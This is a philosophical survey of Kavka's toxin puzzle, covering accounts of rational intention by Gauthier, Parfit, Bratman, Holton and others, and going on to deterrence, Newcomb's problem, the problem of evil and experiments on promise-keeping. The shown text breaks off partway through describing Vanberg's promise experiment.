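One reply is that intentions sometimes make acts rational. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, begins with an example from Howard Sobel. Someone offers you a nickel, to be paid at once, if you now intend to hand over a red pencil in five minutes. You keep the nickel whether or not you hand over the pencil. Before you form the intention, you have no reason to hand it over and one reason not to, the slight bother. Mintoff thinks a rational person could still form the intention. Since rational people do not intend to do irrational things, he infers that the intention makes it rational to hand over the pencil.

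Mintoff considers four explanations of how this could happen. An intention might simply consist of desires and beliefs, so that when you come to intend something, you come to want it most. This would not help with the toxin, because making yourself want to drink it to get the money is as hard as making yourself intend to. Or an intention might make an act more attractive indirectly, such as when you like to follow through on your decisions. Kavka excludes people who have such a motive for drinking.

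Alternatively, a decision might make the act rational by removing every alternative to it. Sobel describes a woman who wants to be sure that she will not answer the door, and who makes herself mentally unable to do so instead of handcuffing herself to the stove. Mintoff objects that this would not be an intention, because a handcuffed person may still be struggling to get to the door and cannot reconsider when she realises that she has made a mistake. If you did the same in the toxin case, drinking would become something that happens to you, which does not make it a rational choice.

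That leaves Gauthier's kind of explanation, on which a commitment itself provides a justification. Sobel thinks this is like magic, because adopting a useful intention would be enough to make an act rational. Mintoff is more sympathetic, mainly because he finds faults in the other three explanations. But his argument by elimination depends on the claim that the act has become rational, and the pencil example is weak evidence for that. Handing over the pencil is so little trouble that most people would do it out of politeness or habit. If someone had neither motive and found after five minutes that she would rather keep the pencil, she would not seem irrational for keeping it.

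On Gauthier's account, your intention to drink limits which acts you should consider, and not drinking is no longer among them. Gauthier therefore at least does not have to say how much weight the intention has against a day of illness. This describes how the commitment would work, but it does not answer the bootstrapping objection, because it does not explain why you should accept the limit once you have the money.

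### Dispositions worth having

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that it can be rational to give yourself a disposition and irrational to act on it. His main target is an earlier form of Gauthier's theory, which holds that an act is rational if it results from a disposition it is in your interests to have.

In one example from this debate, an eccentric offers you ten million dollars to press a button that will dispose you, for the next four hours, to tear out a handful of your hair whenever somebody shouts "Eureka!" You press it, take the money and go home, where your roommate soon shouts the word. Pressing the button was plainly rational, but it is hard to believe that tearing out your hair is rational too.

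This example is less damaging to Gauthier's 1994 theory than it looks. You could have pressed the button while intending to resist its effects, so keeping your hair is intentionally compatible with having pressed it. The same is true of Parfit's case, taken from Thomas Schelling, in which a man makes himself immune to a robber's threats by taking a drug that drives him temporarily mad. The earlier theory implies that his mad acts are rational because they come from a useful state, but he could have taken the drug without intending to act madly. The toxin case differs because you can acquire the useful state only by deciding to drink.

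Another of Parfit's examples is harder to answer. You are on a desert island with a man who keeps threatening to set off a bomb unless you do as he says. Each of you can tell what the other is disposed to do, so you protect yourself by becoming someone who ignores threats. This disposition once saved your life. Now, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow you both up unless you give him a coconut, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. You should obviously give him the coconut.

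Suppose you became a threat-ignorer by firmly resolving to ignore threats. Without that resolution you would have died years ago, so your life will have gone better even if you now refuse and die. On Gauthier's two-expectation test, it seems you should refuse. A defender could answer that the lapse and the rescue were surprises, and that a commitment need not survive surprises. But it would be absurd to die for a coconut even if you had foreseen the risk of something like this when you made the resolution.

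Parfit suggests that Gauthier could retreat to the claim that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is making your life go better. You could then hand over the coconut. But this claim no longer supports drinking the toxin, because being disposed to drink was useful only until midnight, when the scanner checked your intention. By the afternoon, the disposition can only make you ill.

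Gauthier argued, in an exchange with David Lewis about nuclear deterrence, that anyone who accepts a policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit replies that the benefits of such policies come from having the intention, and that the acts are unwelcome side-effects. The toxin puzzle is an unusually clear case because the billionaire pays only for the intention.

### Promises to yourself and courses of action

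Levy examines two arguments for the Rational Action Principle. The first treats the intention as a promise to yourself. Levy thinks such a promise is too weak a reason to drink, and he denies that breaking it would be morally wrong. Gauthier never explicitly uses this argument, and in a later paper that Levy quotes, Gauthier says that a rational person need not treat her earlier self as another person with claims on her.

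In the second argument, which is his own, Gauthier compares whole courses of action and concludes that intending to drink and then drinking is better than doing neither. Levy agrees, but denies that this makes drinking better than not drinking. Gauthier judges a course of action by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative course. Levy argues that, to be consistent, he should judge acts the same way, and drinking has a worse outcome than not drinking. Levy finds no argument in Gauthier for treating acts differently. A good course of action can contain an irrational act, even if people do better by sticking to good courses.

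Levy is right that a good course of action can have a bad part, but the charge of inconsistency is too strong. It can be consistent to judge a set of rules by its results and a particular decision by the rules. We judge football's rules by whether they make for good matches, but a referee should award a penalty when the rules require it, even if the match would be better without one. Gauthier still has a problem, because the referee's reason to apply the rules is that the players rely on them, and nobody is relying on you to drink the toxin.

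### Whether rationality defeats itself

Gauthier argues that acts should be judged differently because rationality otherwise defeats itself. His critics agree that the intention is worth having, but they think a rational person cannot form it by deliberating, since drinking would be irrational. On their view, her best hope is to bypass her own rationality, perhaps with a hypnotist's help. Gauthier thinks a theory without this result is better if one is available. He answers critics who find it mad to drink the toxin by saying that it is mad not to be the sort of person who would drink it.

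These critics can consistently accept that people who would drink the toxin end up richer, and that it would be rational to take a pill that turned you into such a person, while holding that you act irrationally when you drink it. Gauthier does not accuse them of contradicting themselves. As Parfit points out, the usual theory of self-interest also implies that you should acquire useful dispositions if you can. It differs from Gauthier's theory only on whether the acts that follow are rational.

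Every theory of rationality has to allow that irrationality is sometimes beneficial. The online essay *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* imagines a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone above a minimum level of rationality. You would be better off below that level, but this is no reason to revise our idea of good reasoning. Gauthier similarly agrees that a demon could make it rational to hold false beliefs about rationality. Parfit adds that if the demon rewarded the belief that only people called Bertie who wear pink bow ties can act rationally, the belief would be useful but still false.

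Gauthier can reply that acts are unlike beliefs because which acts are rational depends entirely on what counts as good deliberation. But this is the point in dispute. By the afternoon, you can see that drinking will bring you only a day of pain, and that looks like a strong reason not to drink, whatever way of deliberating has served you best so far.

Gauthier's own theory is also sometimes self-defeating. If one payment in ten fails to arrive, his rational agent cannot form an unconditional intention that would be worth $890,000 on average. He concedes that no way of deliberating can make your life go best as judged from every point in time, so he can claim only that rationality is self-defeating less often on his theory. That would be an advantage when choosing how to live, but it is not clear why it should be evidence about which acts are rational.

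MacIntosh doubts that Gauthier's theory has even this advantage, because of what he calls the reversion problem. His examples are agreements and deterrence, but the problem also arises with the toxin. At midnight, you benefit from intending to drink. Once the money has arrived, you benefit from forming a new intention not to drink. If an intention is rational whenever forming it and carrying it out would leave you better off, the new one is rational as well. You can foresee this at midnight, which brings back the original difficulty of intending to drink.

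Gauthier can reply that you could not have formed the midnight intention while planning to replace it, so replacing it is incompatible with what you did at midnight and fails his test. MacIntosh would ask why you should keep using the test. It is supposed to be rational because it makes your life go well, but from now on your life will go better without it. To answer, Gauthier has to judge ways of deliberating by their effect on your whole life, including the part that is over, whereas his critics judge them, like acts, by the difference they can still make.

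MacIntosh's own solution is that if you would benefit from intending to do something you don't want to do, you should first acquire a desire that the act would satisfy. Someone who came to want to drink the toxin for its own sake could intend to drink it. But then she would have an ordinary motive for drinking, like the masochists whom the case has to exclude.

Gauthier makes a good case that you are better off being someone who would drink the toxin. But concluding that drinking it is rational requires the further premise that past benefits can justify a present harm that brings no more benefits. People who keep promises may find this premise natural, but a promise gives someone else a claim on you, and nobody has such a claim in the toxin case. Little supports the premise there except the wish for a theory on which rational people can win the money.

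### Newcomb's problem

The dispute resembles one about Newcomb's problem, which Kirtley (2009) compares with the toxin puzzle. In Newcomb's problem, box A contains $1,000, and box B contains either a million dollars or nothing. You may take both boxes or only box B. A very reliable Predictor put the million in box B if it predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left box B empty. You don't know what it predicted, but you know it cannot change the contents once the game has begun.

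In both puzzles, by the time you act, you can no longer affect whether you get the million dollars. Taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 better off whatever is in box B, just as not drinking leaves you $10,000 better off whatever is in your bank account. Yet people who would take only box B tend to leave with a million, and if Gauthier is right, so would people who are prepared to drink the toxin. Anyone who thinks the rational choice must be the one made by people who end up richer will be tempted to take one box and to drink.

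But the money in Newcomb's problem depends on what the Predictor thinks you will do, so if you take both boxes and find a million dollars in box B, it has made a mistake. The billionaire's scanner detects only what you intend at midnight. If you win the money and then change your mind, the scanner's reading was still correct. Newcomb's problem also requires just one choice, which you can make without difficulty, whereas in the toxin puzzle it is hard to form the intention in the first place.

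The puzzles also differ in what you can learn from your act. In Newcomb's problem, taking only box B is good evidence that the million is there, and some philosophers think this is a reason to take only that box. In the toxin puzzle, you can check your bank balance in the morning, and once you have, drinking gives you no further evidence about whether you won.

Even so, Kavka has good reason to remove any evidence that winners drank. Suppose a person never checks her balance and treats her own acts as evidence of whether she has won. Let q be the chance that someone who drinks has won, and r the chance that someone who doesn't drink has won. If the prize is M and the illness is priced at T, she would compare qM − T with rM and prefer to drink whenever q − r is greater than T/M. With an illness priced at $10,000 and a prize of $1,000,000, that threshold is one percentage point. So if winners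 were slightly more likely to drink than losers, she would think she had a reason to drink, and the case would no longer be one in which she has a reason only to intend.

In Kavka's story, either you are the first person to receive the offer, or earlier winners drank the toxin less often than losers did. In the second case, drinking would be evidence that you had lost, so even someone who treats their choice as evidence of whether they won would not drink.

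## When a plan should be kept after its benefit has arrived

Gauthier's critics usually hold that you should do whatever looks best from now on, regardless of what you planned. This implies, as they want, that you should not drink the toxin, but it is less convincing about temptation. Someone who has resolved to stop after one drink often then finds that another would be better, and most people think she should keep to her resolution. Michael Bratman tries to explain why she should keep to her plan but you should not drink the toxin.

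In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1998) begins with why people make plans. They have too little time and attention to think everything through as they go, and they can organise long projects only if they can predict what they will do. Plans must be fairly stable to help with either problem. The difficult cases are those in which everything has turned out as expected, but another act now looks better than the planned one.

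### Sophistication and resolution

Holton's lecture notes (2009, *Strength of Will*) quote Bratman's exact version of the linking principle. It applies if deliberation leads you to rationally settle now on doing something later, should certain circumstances arise, and you expect to have rational control then over whether you do it. According to the principle, you do not now believe that, in those circumstances, you should give up the intention and do something else. The deliberation condition excludes intentions produced by hypnotists, and the control condition excludes Gauthier's couch, where you would have no choice to make in the morning.

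The standard view, as Holton calls it, is the separate claim that what it is rational to do at a given time depends on how you rank your options then.

Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, gives an example of temptation. You like wine with dinner but want to work afterwards, and a second glass would spoil the work. Before dinner you rank one glass above two. During dinner, with the second glass on offer, you rank two above one, just this once. You know in advance that your ranking will change.

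Sophistication, the approach of McClennen's sophisticated choosers, means accepting both the linking principle and the standard view. If you accept both, you win nothing from the billionaire, and at dinner you lose your evening's work. You foresee that you will rank the second glass higher, so by the standard view drinking it will be rational, and by the linking principle you cannot rationally plan to refuse it.

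Resolution, the approach of McClennen's resolute choosers, keeps the linking principle and drops the standard view. Under this approach, you carry out the plan unless your information or basic values have changed unexpectedly, so you stop at one glass but also drink the toxin. Bratman objects that this ignores the fact that someone acting at a particular time can affect only what happens afterwards. In his notes, Holton compares the resolute person to a machine locked into its plan.

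### The no-regret condition

Bratman's solution keeps the linking principle and makes an exception to the standard view. Normally you should act on your present ranking. But you should stick to your plan in spite of that ranking if you expect two things:

1. If you stick to the plan, you will be glad when it is over that you did.
2. If you do not stick to it, you will wish when it is over that you had.

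At the end of the evening, you will be glad if you stopped at one glass and sorry if you did not, so both halves of the condition hold and you should refuse the second glass. Both halves fail for the toxin. If you drink it, you will spend a day in pain knowing that the money was yours anyway. If you don't, you will be healthy and rich, and you won't wish you had drunk it. So drinking would be irrational, and by the linking principle you cannot rationally intend to drink.

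| | Second glass of wine | Toxin |
|---|---|---|
| Sophistication | You drink it | You win nothing and do not drink |
| Resolution | You refuse it | You win the million and drink |
| No-regret condition | You refuse it | You win nothing and do not drink |

In both cases, when the time comes to act, the plan was the best one to adopt, nothing unexpected has happened, and you would now rather do something else. But by the end of the evening, you again prefer one glass to two. After the toxin, no earlier preference can return, because you never preferred drinking it to not drinking it, and even at midnight you wanted only to have the intention.

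Gauthier might say that, while ill from the toxin, you could still be glad that you were the sort of person who drinks it. But you would then be comparing your life with one in which you never formed the intention. Under Bratman's condition, you compare keeping the plan with dropping it at the last moment, when you already have the money.

The condition does not allow you to collect the money and then drop the plan. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, reads Bratman as recommending this, and objects that nobody can intend what they know they will not do. The objection is reasonable, but it does not apply to Bratman's view, because the linking principle already rules out forming an intention that you expect to have good reason to abandon.

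It is not obvious why a feeling you will have later should overrule what you prefer now. Bratman answers that people who make plans normally identify with how they will see things when the plan is over. He also treats existing plans as a modest default. Departing from a plan needs justification, but having the plan adds no new reason for the planned act, so Bratman avoids the bootstrapping objection. Your present preference for departing is usually enough justification, and ignoring it would be what he calls "policy worship". It is not enough if you know that you will regret acting on it.

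Bratman has a second argument for refusing the wine. Your rule of one glass organises what you do over many evenings, while your preference for a second glass concerns only tonight, so the rule has a better claim to represent where you stand. This argument does little to support drinking the toxin, because your wish to avoid a day of pointless pain is at least as lasting as any plan you made at midnight.

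Holton thinks the no-regret condition demands too much. In his example, Yuri is in love with both Tonia and Lara, and he vows undying commitment to whichever one he is with. Since he keeps seeing both, he keeps breaking his vows, and soon nobody trusts anybody. It would plainly be rational for him to choose one woman and stay with her. But if Yuri is contented by nature, he won't regret ending up with either, so he fails the second half of the condition, which requires that he would regret abandoning his choice. If he is discontented, he will have regrets whatever he does, so he fails the first half, which requires that he would not regret keeping to it. If he wavers between the two moods, he doesn't satisfy either half for long.

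Yuri's case shows that it can be rational to keep a commitment that fails the condition. The case does not support drinking the toxin, because constancy would benefit Yuri in the future. Holton treats regret as evidence that someone has made a substantial mistake, but denies that regret in itself makes the choice irrational.

### Declining to reconsider

Holton's own account turns on whether you should reopen the question at all. His lecture notes distinguish two versions of the linking principle:

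- **Weak Link:** do not form an intention if you believe that, when the time comes, you should reconsider it and revise it.
- **Strong Link:** do not form an intention if you believe that, were you to reconsider it when the time comes, you should revise it.

The second follows from the first if we add the premise that you should reconsider an intention whenever you expect that doing so would lead you to reasonably revise it. Holton rejects this premise, and Strong Link with it, because of an example.

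You are defending a ship. Your instruments show an attacker somewhere within a 30-degree arc to the north-east. You could wait, calculate its exact position and fire a single missile. But you expect more attacks and need to attend to them, so you form the intention to fire a barrage across the whole arc at the best moment. If you reopened the question then, you would work out the position and fire one missile. Your intention is still rational, because reopening the question would take time you need for the other attacks.

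Holton concludes that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan, even if you would have changed your mind had you done so. But if you do reconsider and decide that you ought to revise the plan, it is irrational not to revise it. Holton's *Rational Resolve* (2004) applies this to temptation, which, he notes, seems to change people's beliefs about what is best as well as their desires. Someone who has resolved to have only one glass of wine at dinner, and sticks to it without reconsidering, does not act against a judgment that a second glass would be better, because she never makes that judgment.

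In a later version of Holton's account, a resolution is an intention plus a second intention not to let temptation shift the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can wear down the second intention as easily as the first. If so, Holton may be right about when it is rational not to reconsider, but he has not explained how people manage not to.

The distinction seems to offer a way to win the million. Weak Link rules out intending to drink only if you should reconsider tomorrow. If it would be rational to drink without reconsidering, it may also be rational to intend to drink. Holton allows that people may be psychologically unable to form the intention, but denies that this would show it to be irrational. He asks how we would bring up children in a world with many toxin cases. We already teach children not to reconsider once they have made a promise or knowingly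 led someone to rely on them.

A child brought up never to reopen such questions could probably win. As an adult, she would expect to drink the toxin, so she would meet Mele's condition that you must not be convinced you won't even try. It is less clear that drinking it would be rational. The ship's commander does not know where the attacker is and would need time to find out, whereas you know at midnight what you would conclude tomorrow, and refusing the toxin takes no time. Someone could reply that you considered the matter fully at midnight and need not consider it again. But at midnight you concluded that the intention was worth having, while already knowing that drinking the toxin was not.

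### A toxin case with no regret

Hinchman (2010) removes this difference in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* by giving you something to lose by reconsidering. Suppose you have to give an important lecture tomorrow afternoon, and you have just thought of a serious objection to your argument. Reconsidering whether to drink the toxin would distract you from preparing, and that would be worse for you than the illness, which won't begin until the evening. If you can't imagine being so anxious, suppose instead that a second billionaire offers you another million for keeping the intention, without deliberating again, until it is time to act.

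The case satisfies both halves of Bratman's condition. You won't regret drinking, because drinking without further thought left you free to prepare the lecture. If you don't drink, you will regret it, because you will have stopped to reconsider. Yet Hinchman thinks you can't form the intention here, just as you can't in Kavka's case, though he had earlier thought you could. He sees the new case as two toxin puzzles joined. One benefit comes from forming the intention and the other from keeping it, and neither comes from drinking. If you can't form an intention to get the first kind of benefit, you can't keep it to get the second.

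Hinchman argues that you expect it to be reasonable tomorrow not to deliberate again, but you do not expect it to be reasonable to carry out an intention to drink. He therefore revises the condition to concern regret at having trusted your earlier self. When you act on an intention without reopening the question, you rely on the self who formed it. You will be content to have relied on her after resisting the second glass, but after drinking the toxin you will regret letting her make you ill for nothing.

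Hinchman is convincing about the second billionaire, who pays you for keeping the intention until the time to act, which leaves you free to refuse at the last moment. The lecture case is harder, because if turning down the toxin would wreck your preparations, you can expect to drink it, and you are in nearly the same position as the ship's commander. The case seems impossible mainly because nobody needs to deliberate to see that a vial of toxin is not worth drinking. Hinchman concedes that the billionaire might refuse to pay for intentions that depend on such consequences, but that would be a new rule.

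Hinchman (2017), who criticises both Holton and Bratman, argues that committing to a course of action involves expecting to be swept along, when the time comes, by a story you see yourself taking part in.

### Exceptions to the linking principle

Bratman, Holton and Gauthier all rely on some form of the linking principle. Rudy-Hiller thinks it is false, though he does not argue the point in full. He cites a possible counterexample from Clarke, who calls the linking principle the "coherence principle". He also appeals to Mele's example of Ted, who is doomed to drink any toxin near him. Ted rationally forms the intention to drink, but it may not be rational for him to carry it out, since he gains nothing by drinking intentionally.

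Ted is a counterexample to the simple version of the principle, which says that to intend something rationally, you must expect that carrying out the intention will be rational. He does not refute Bratman's exact version, because it applies only to people who expect to control whether they do the act, and Ted controls only whether he does it intentionally. Bratman's version also rules out only intentions that you think you should later abandon for something else, and Ted sees no reason to abandon his. An exception relevant to your case would need someone who can refuse the toxin, expects to have good reason to refuse it, and is still rational in forming the intention to drink it.

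### Autonomous effects in a decision model

van Hees and Roy reach the conflict from decision theory, where the usual models attach a payoff to each final outcome and ignore the intention that led to it. To add autonomous effects, they borrow Bratman's example of two bomber pilots. Terror Bomber bombs a school in order to kill the children and frighten the population. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that the school next to it will be destroyed. If we describe their options simply as bombing and not bombing, they make the same choice with the same result, but only Terror Bomber is likely to face prosecution for intending to kill children.

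The remedy is to assign payoffs to an outcome together with the plan that produced it. We can tell which plan each pilot had from what he would have done if the school had been empty. Strategic Bomber would still have dropped his bombs, and Terror Bomber would not.

This is enough for intentions that people already have. The toxin puzzle is about forming one, so van Hees and Roy also treat forming an intention as a move in the decision tree. On their account, your preferences clash with the consistency rule that links forming the intention with drinking, not with the intention to drink by itself. They prove that whenever someone can form an intention to do one thing and will later be able to do another, some set of payoffs makes it impossible both to obey that rule and to follow the plan with the highest payoff.

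Bratman's linking principle serves a similar purpose to the consistency rule. He accepts that a rational person will sometimes miss the best payoff, but he uses the no-regret condition to keep them from also missing it in cases of temptation.

### A God who must not intervene

In *Evil and God's Toxin Puzzle*, Pittard finds the same structure in the philosophy of religion. Some theists hold that God permits evil because human responsibility is valuable. Suppose Lola can choose between a good act and a bad one that would make Cyril suffer unless God intervened. If God would protect Cyril whatever she did, Lola could not take credit for sparing him. For her to have serious responsibility, it must be true that God would not intervene if she chose badly.

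But if Lola chooses badly, the good that God was holding back for is lost, Cyril is about to suffer, and God has every reason to help him. A perfectly rational God would therefore intervene, and so could never have given Lola the responsibility. The no-regret condition would not solve this problem, because nothing that happens later would make God glad to have let Cyril suffer.

The case differs from Kavka's in that God faces the "toxin" only if the hoped-for good fails to arrive. Pittard gives a coin toss as a closer parallel. If it lands heads, you get no money, but you can choose to drink a toxin that causes a minute of nausea. If it lands tails, you get a million dollars, provided you would have drunk the toxin if it had landed heads. Once the coin has landed heads, drinking seems pointless.

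Kavka's ban on side arrangements does not apply to God, but Pittard doubts that such arrangements would work. It is unclear whether an omnipotent being can bind itself. God could promise not to intervene, but no good person would hold God to a promise that only lets Cyril suffer. It is also implausible that each intervention would be worse in itself than the evil it prevented. Constant rescues might mislead people about how much their choices matter, but this assumes that some of their choices do matter, which is in question here.

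Pittard's preferred solution is that God faces such choices many times. Suppose the coin toss will be repeated a large but indefinite number of times, and the first toss lands heads. If you are rational, you will treat like cases alike, so drinking now is conclusive evidence that you would drink on later heads. You win the money on later tails because you would drink on heads. Evidential decision theory, which judges acts by what they are evidence for, therefore recommends drinking. Pittard adds that by drinking you endorse a policy for all similar tosses, which may cause you to follow it later.

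Standard causal decision theory still recommends refusing, because it judges an act by the difference it makes. If drinking is the rational choice, you would drink on later heads even if you refused this time, so drinking now changes nothing. Pittard responds with a game in which Gavin and Hilda, in separate rooms, each win a million dollars if at least one of them presses a button that gives a mild shock. Surely Gavin should press, even though, if pressing is the rational choice, he knows that Hilda will press too and his own pressing will make no difference. Pittard concludes that it can be rational to help bring about a good result that would have happened anyway.

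The game is less decisive than it seems. If avoiding the shock is worth $10 to Gavin, he should press as long as he thinks there is more than a 1 in 100,000 chance that Hilda won't. Pittard rules out this doubt by making both players certain of each other's rationality, but any real person would have it, and it may explain the feeling that Gavin should press.

Even if Pittard is right, repetition cannot justify every refusal to intervene. If God knew that a choice was the last one, he would have no reason to hold back for the sake of later choices. A uniquely bad evil raises a similar problem. Suppose the billionaire announces before the 23rd toss that heads will bring a red toxin, twice as unpleasant as all the others and never offered again. Refusing it would lose you nothing in later tosses, so you would refuse it and therefore cannot win on that toss. Human extinction would be uniquely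 bad, and it would also be more or less the last evil involving human choices. On Pittard's solution, God would apparently have to prevent it, which would mean that people do not have the power to destroy their own species.

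## Getting people to commit through rewards, assurances and threats

The toxin puzzle's billionaire with a brain scanner is far-fetched, but people often benefit from having an intention because somebody else detects it and reacts. Kavka studied the gravest example, nuclear deterrence, five years before he published the puzzle.

### Intending to retaliate

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only if its leaders really intend to retaliate. If they bluffed, leaks or spies would probably expose them. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race. The leaders know that they would then have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

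Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation. You are in one if you reasonably and correctly believe four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, you probably have to intend to harm innocent people if it occurs.
2. The intention would very probably prevent the offence.
3. The harm you threaten is very large, but roughly equal to the harm of the offence or smaller.
4. If the offence occurred, you would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

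Suppose bluffing about retaliation would leave a 20 per cent chance of an attack that kills 50 million people. A real intention to retaliate would cut the chance to 1 per cent, but retaliation would kill another 50 million. The expected number of deaths is 10 million with the bluff and 1 million with the intention. Yet once an attack has happened, retaliating would kill 50 million more people and save nobody.

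Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention to do something wrong. This contradicts the principle that it is wrong to intend what you know to be wrong, which he calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle. The principle is usually sound because intentions matter mainly through the acts they lead to. But a deterrent intention also has autonomous effects, Kavka's term for effects that do not depend on anyone carrying it out, and here they include preventing a war.

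The argument assumes that preventing a catastrophe can override other moral considerations. Kavka limits the assumption to cases with at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, so that even people who think killing the innocent is always wrong might accept it. They can still reject his conclusion if they also think that intending to kill the innocent is always wrong. Anthony Kenny had argued against nuclear deterrence on that ground.

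Kavka also argues that a rational and morally good leader could not intend to retaliate, for much the same reason that you cannot intend to drink the toxin. A vengeful leader could, because he would want to punish the attackers whatever the cost to others. A good leader might therefore be right to try to corrupt herself, perhaps through re-education, until she was willing to retaliate. Kavka finds this conclusion hard to accept and admits that he sees no entirely satisfactory way to avoid it.

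He expected few real cases to meet all four conditions, because bluffing is usually a promising option. David Lewis, who sided with Kavka against Gauthier in *Devil's Bargains*, likewise warned that not every case of deterrence is paradoxical.

Kroon's *Just Imagine* describes a lower-stakes case that Kavka also had in mind. A woman wants her partner to stop cheating, and a sincere threat to leave him would probably work. But she can't bluff, and she would be worse off leaving him than staying, even if he kept cheating. Kroon argues, against Kavka, that a rational person can form both the intention to leave and the intention to drink the toxin by working through the choice in imagination beforehand, much as someone afraid of heights might resolve to do a bungee jump. This account fits the jump better than the toxin, since someone who jumps has at least faced a fear.

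### Two farmers

Gauthier adapts a story from David Hume in which the benefit comes from another person's help. Your crops will be ready next week and your neighbour's in a fortnight. You would both do better harvesting together, but she will help you only if she expects you to help her afterwards. You are about to sell your farm and retire to Florida, so you don't need her goodwill next year or a good reputation in the district, and you have no particular feelings about her. Once your crops are in, helping her will mean work for you with nothing to gain. She can work this out, so you each harvest alone.

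Suppose her help is worth $5,000 to you and returning it would cost you $3,000. You would gain $2,000 from helping each other, and $5,000 if you took her help and left for Florida. These options match drinking and not drinking the toxin after the money has arrived. She is a good judge of sincerity and you are a poor deceiver, so you need to assure her sincerely that you will help. But you can't do that if you expect to have sufficient reason not to help when the time comes.

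On Gauthier's theory, you can give the assurance and should honour it, because you will still end up $2,000 better off than if you had given none. The same applies to assurances that are more generous than necessary. If you offer $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50, you should still pay the $100, provided it is worth that much to you. Sellers would be foolish to deal with a buyer who refused to pay whenever she decided that she could have offered less.

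Helping the neighbour seems much more reasonable than drinking the toxin, but this is weak support for Gauthier. The billionaire doesn't care whether you drink, whereas your neighbour has worked in your fields because she believed you, and she will lose out if you leave. Gauthier tries to exclude such considerations by speaking of assurances, which in his usage are more than statements of intention but lack the moral force of promises. It is hard, though, to read the story without giving your assurance that moral force.

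### Why threats are harder for Gauthier

In Gauthier's next story, you and your neighbour share a lane. She proposes to stop helping with its upkeep, because she knows that you need the lane and would maintain it alone. You could threaten to let it fall into disrepair. If she believed you, she would go on helping. If she stopped anyway, you would have to do all the work yourself or lose the use of the lane, which you would like even less.

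Under Gauthier's test, you should keep a commitment only if you expect to end up at least as well off as if you had never made one. If your threat fails and you carry it out, you will have no usable lane, whereas without the threat you would at least have had a lane that you maintained alone. So you should not carry out the threat, and since you can foresee this, you cannot sincerely make it. An assurance differs because the time to act on it comes after you have received the benefit, while the time to carry out a threat comes only after you have failed to get it.

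Gauthier had earlier defended carrying out threats that have failed to deter. In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) reconstructs one of Gauthier's arguments: nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, it is rational to intend to retaliate, and so retaliation must be rational. Kavka accepts the first step but argues that because retaliating is pointless, a rational person cannot intend to do it.

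The desert-island case about the coconut, which Parfit calls Your Fatal Threat, was aimed at Gauthier's earlier view. In it, you have committed to ignoring threats rather than carrying them out, but the difficulty is similar. The commitment is meant to stop the other man from threatening you, and you have to act on it only if he threatens you anyway. At first, Gauthier accepted that refusing him the coconut and dying would be rational.

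He later held that you should act on a disposition only if you still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better. On this view, you can hand over the coconut, but not in the version Parfit gave in reply, where the disposition had once saved your life.

Parfit grants that keeping a past commitment has some appeal when the commitment is a promise, but he sees little sense in keeping a commitment to ignore threats. The difference may be partly that nobody is relying on you to refuse the coconut, and the man with the bomb wants you to give in. Your neighbour, however, has already harvested your crops and could rightly complain if you left without helping him in return.

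Gauthier defends carrying out some threats by treating them as parts of a policy. A firm might have a policy of retaliating against any competitor that cuts its prices. Suppose the policy has saved the firm $900,000 by deterring several competitors, and then another cuts its prices anyway. If a price war would cost $300,000, the firm will still be $600,000 better off than if it had never had the policy, so it should retaliate. If the war would cost $2 million, it should back down.

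Gauthier calls a threat apocalyptic if carrying it out would lose more than the whole policy could gain, and concludes that no rational person can knowingly and sincerely make one. The obvious example is all-out nuclear retaliation, the case that began the debate, so his view there is close to Kavka's. The smaller threats he still allows face the same objection as drinking the toxin, since the firm will keep its $900,000 whether or not it fights.

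### What a promise adds

If you promise your neighbour that you will help, she becomes entitled to your help. She can demand it, complain if you don't give it, or release you from the promise. She is still entitled to it after your own crops are in, so you have a reason to help her when you would otherwise have none.

A threat does not create this kind of reason. The person you threaten is not entitled to the harm and would gladly release you from any duty to inflict it. Treating the intention as a promise to yourself helps little, because you can release yourself from it. MacIntosh adds that a leader who cares only about minimising harm would have no reason to keep such a promise after an attack, and so could not sincerely make it.

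Economists have tested whether people keep costly promises when they have nothing further to gain. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) paired students as A and B. If A stayed out, each received $5. If A came in, B could keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 unless it came up 1. Rolling cost B $4. A could not be sure what B had done, since rolling a 1 also left A with nothing.

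Sixty-seven per cent of Bs chose to roll when B could first send A a written message, compared with 44 per cent when nobody could send messages. Letting A write to B instead did not help. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version that paid each player $7 if A stayed out. Across both versions, 79 per cent of the Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 per cent of those who could have promised but didn't.

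The second comparison exaggerates the effect of promising, because people who meant to roll anyway were probably more willing to promise. The comparison between having messages and having none is fairer. Bs also chose without knowing whether A had come in, though they knew their choice would count only if A had. They were therefore deciding what to do if A had trusted them, whereas in the toxin case you can check that the money has arrived before deciding whether to drink.

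Concern about reputation does not seem to explain the result. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports statistically indistinguishable results when the experiment was repeated under a double-blind procedure designed to remove that concern. Charness and Dufwenberg suggest that people feel guilty when they give others less than they think those others expect. If so, a promise works by raising expectations, and it would not matter who had raised them.

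In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) tested this with 192 students in Jena, Germany. The students exchanged short messages in pairs, and most promised to roll. One member of each pair, drawn at random, then had a choice like B's, either to keep €14 or to take €10 and roll for the other person. By then, the chooser had nothing more to gain from the promise.

Before the choice, Vanberg gave half of the choosers a new partner. The choosers knew about the switch and could read the messages their new partner had received, but the partners did not know whether they had been switched. Partners who had received a promise therefore had the same grounds for expecting a roll, whether the promise came from their current chooser or from someone else.

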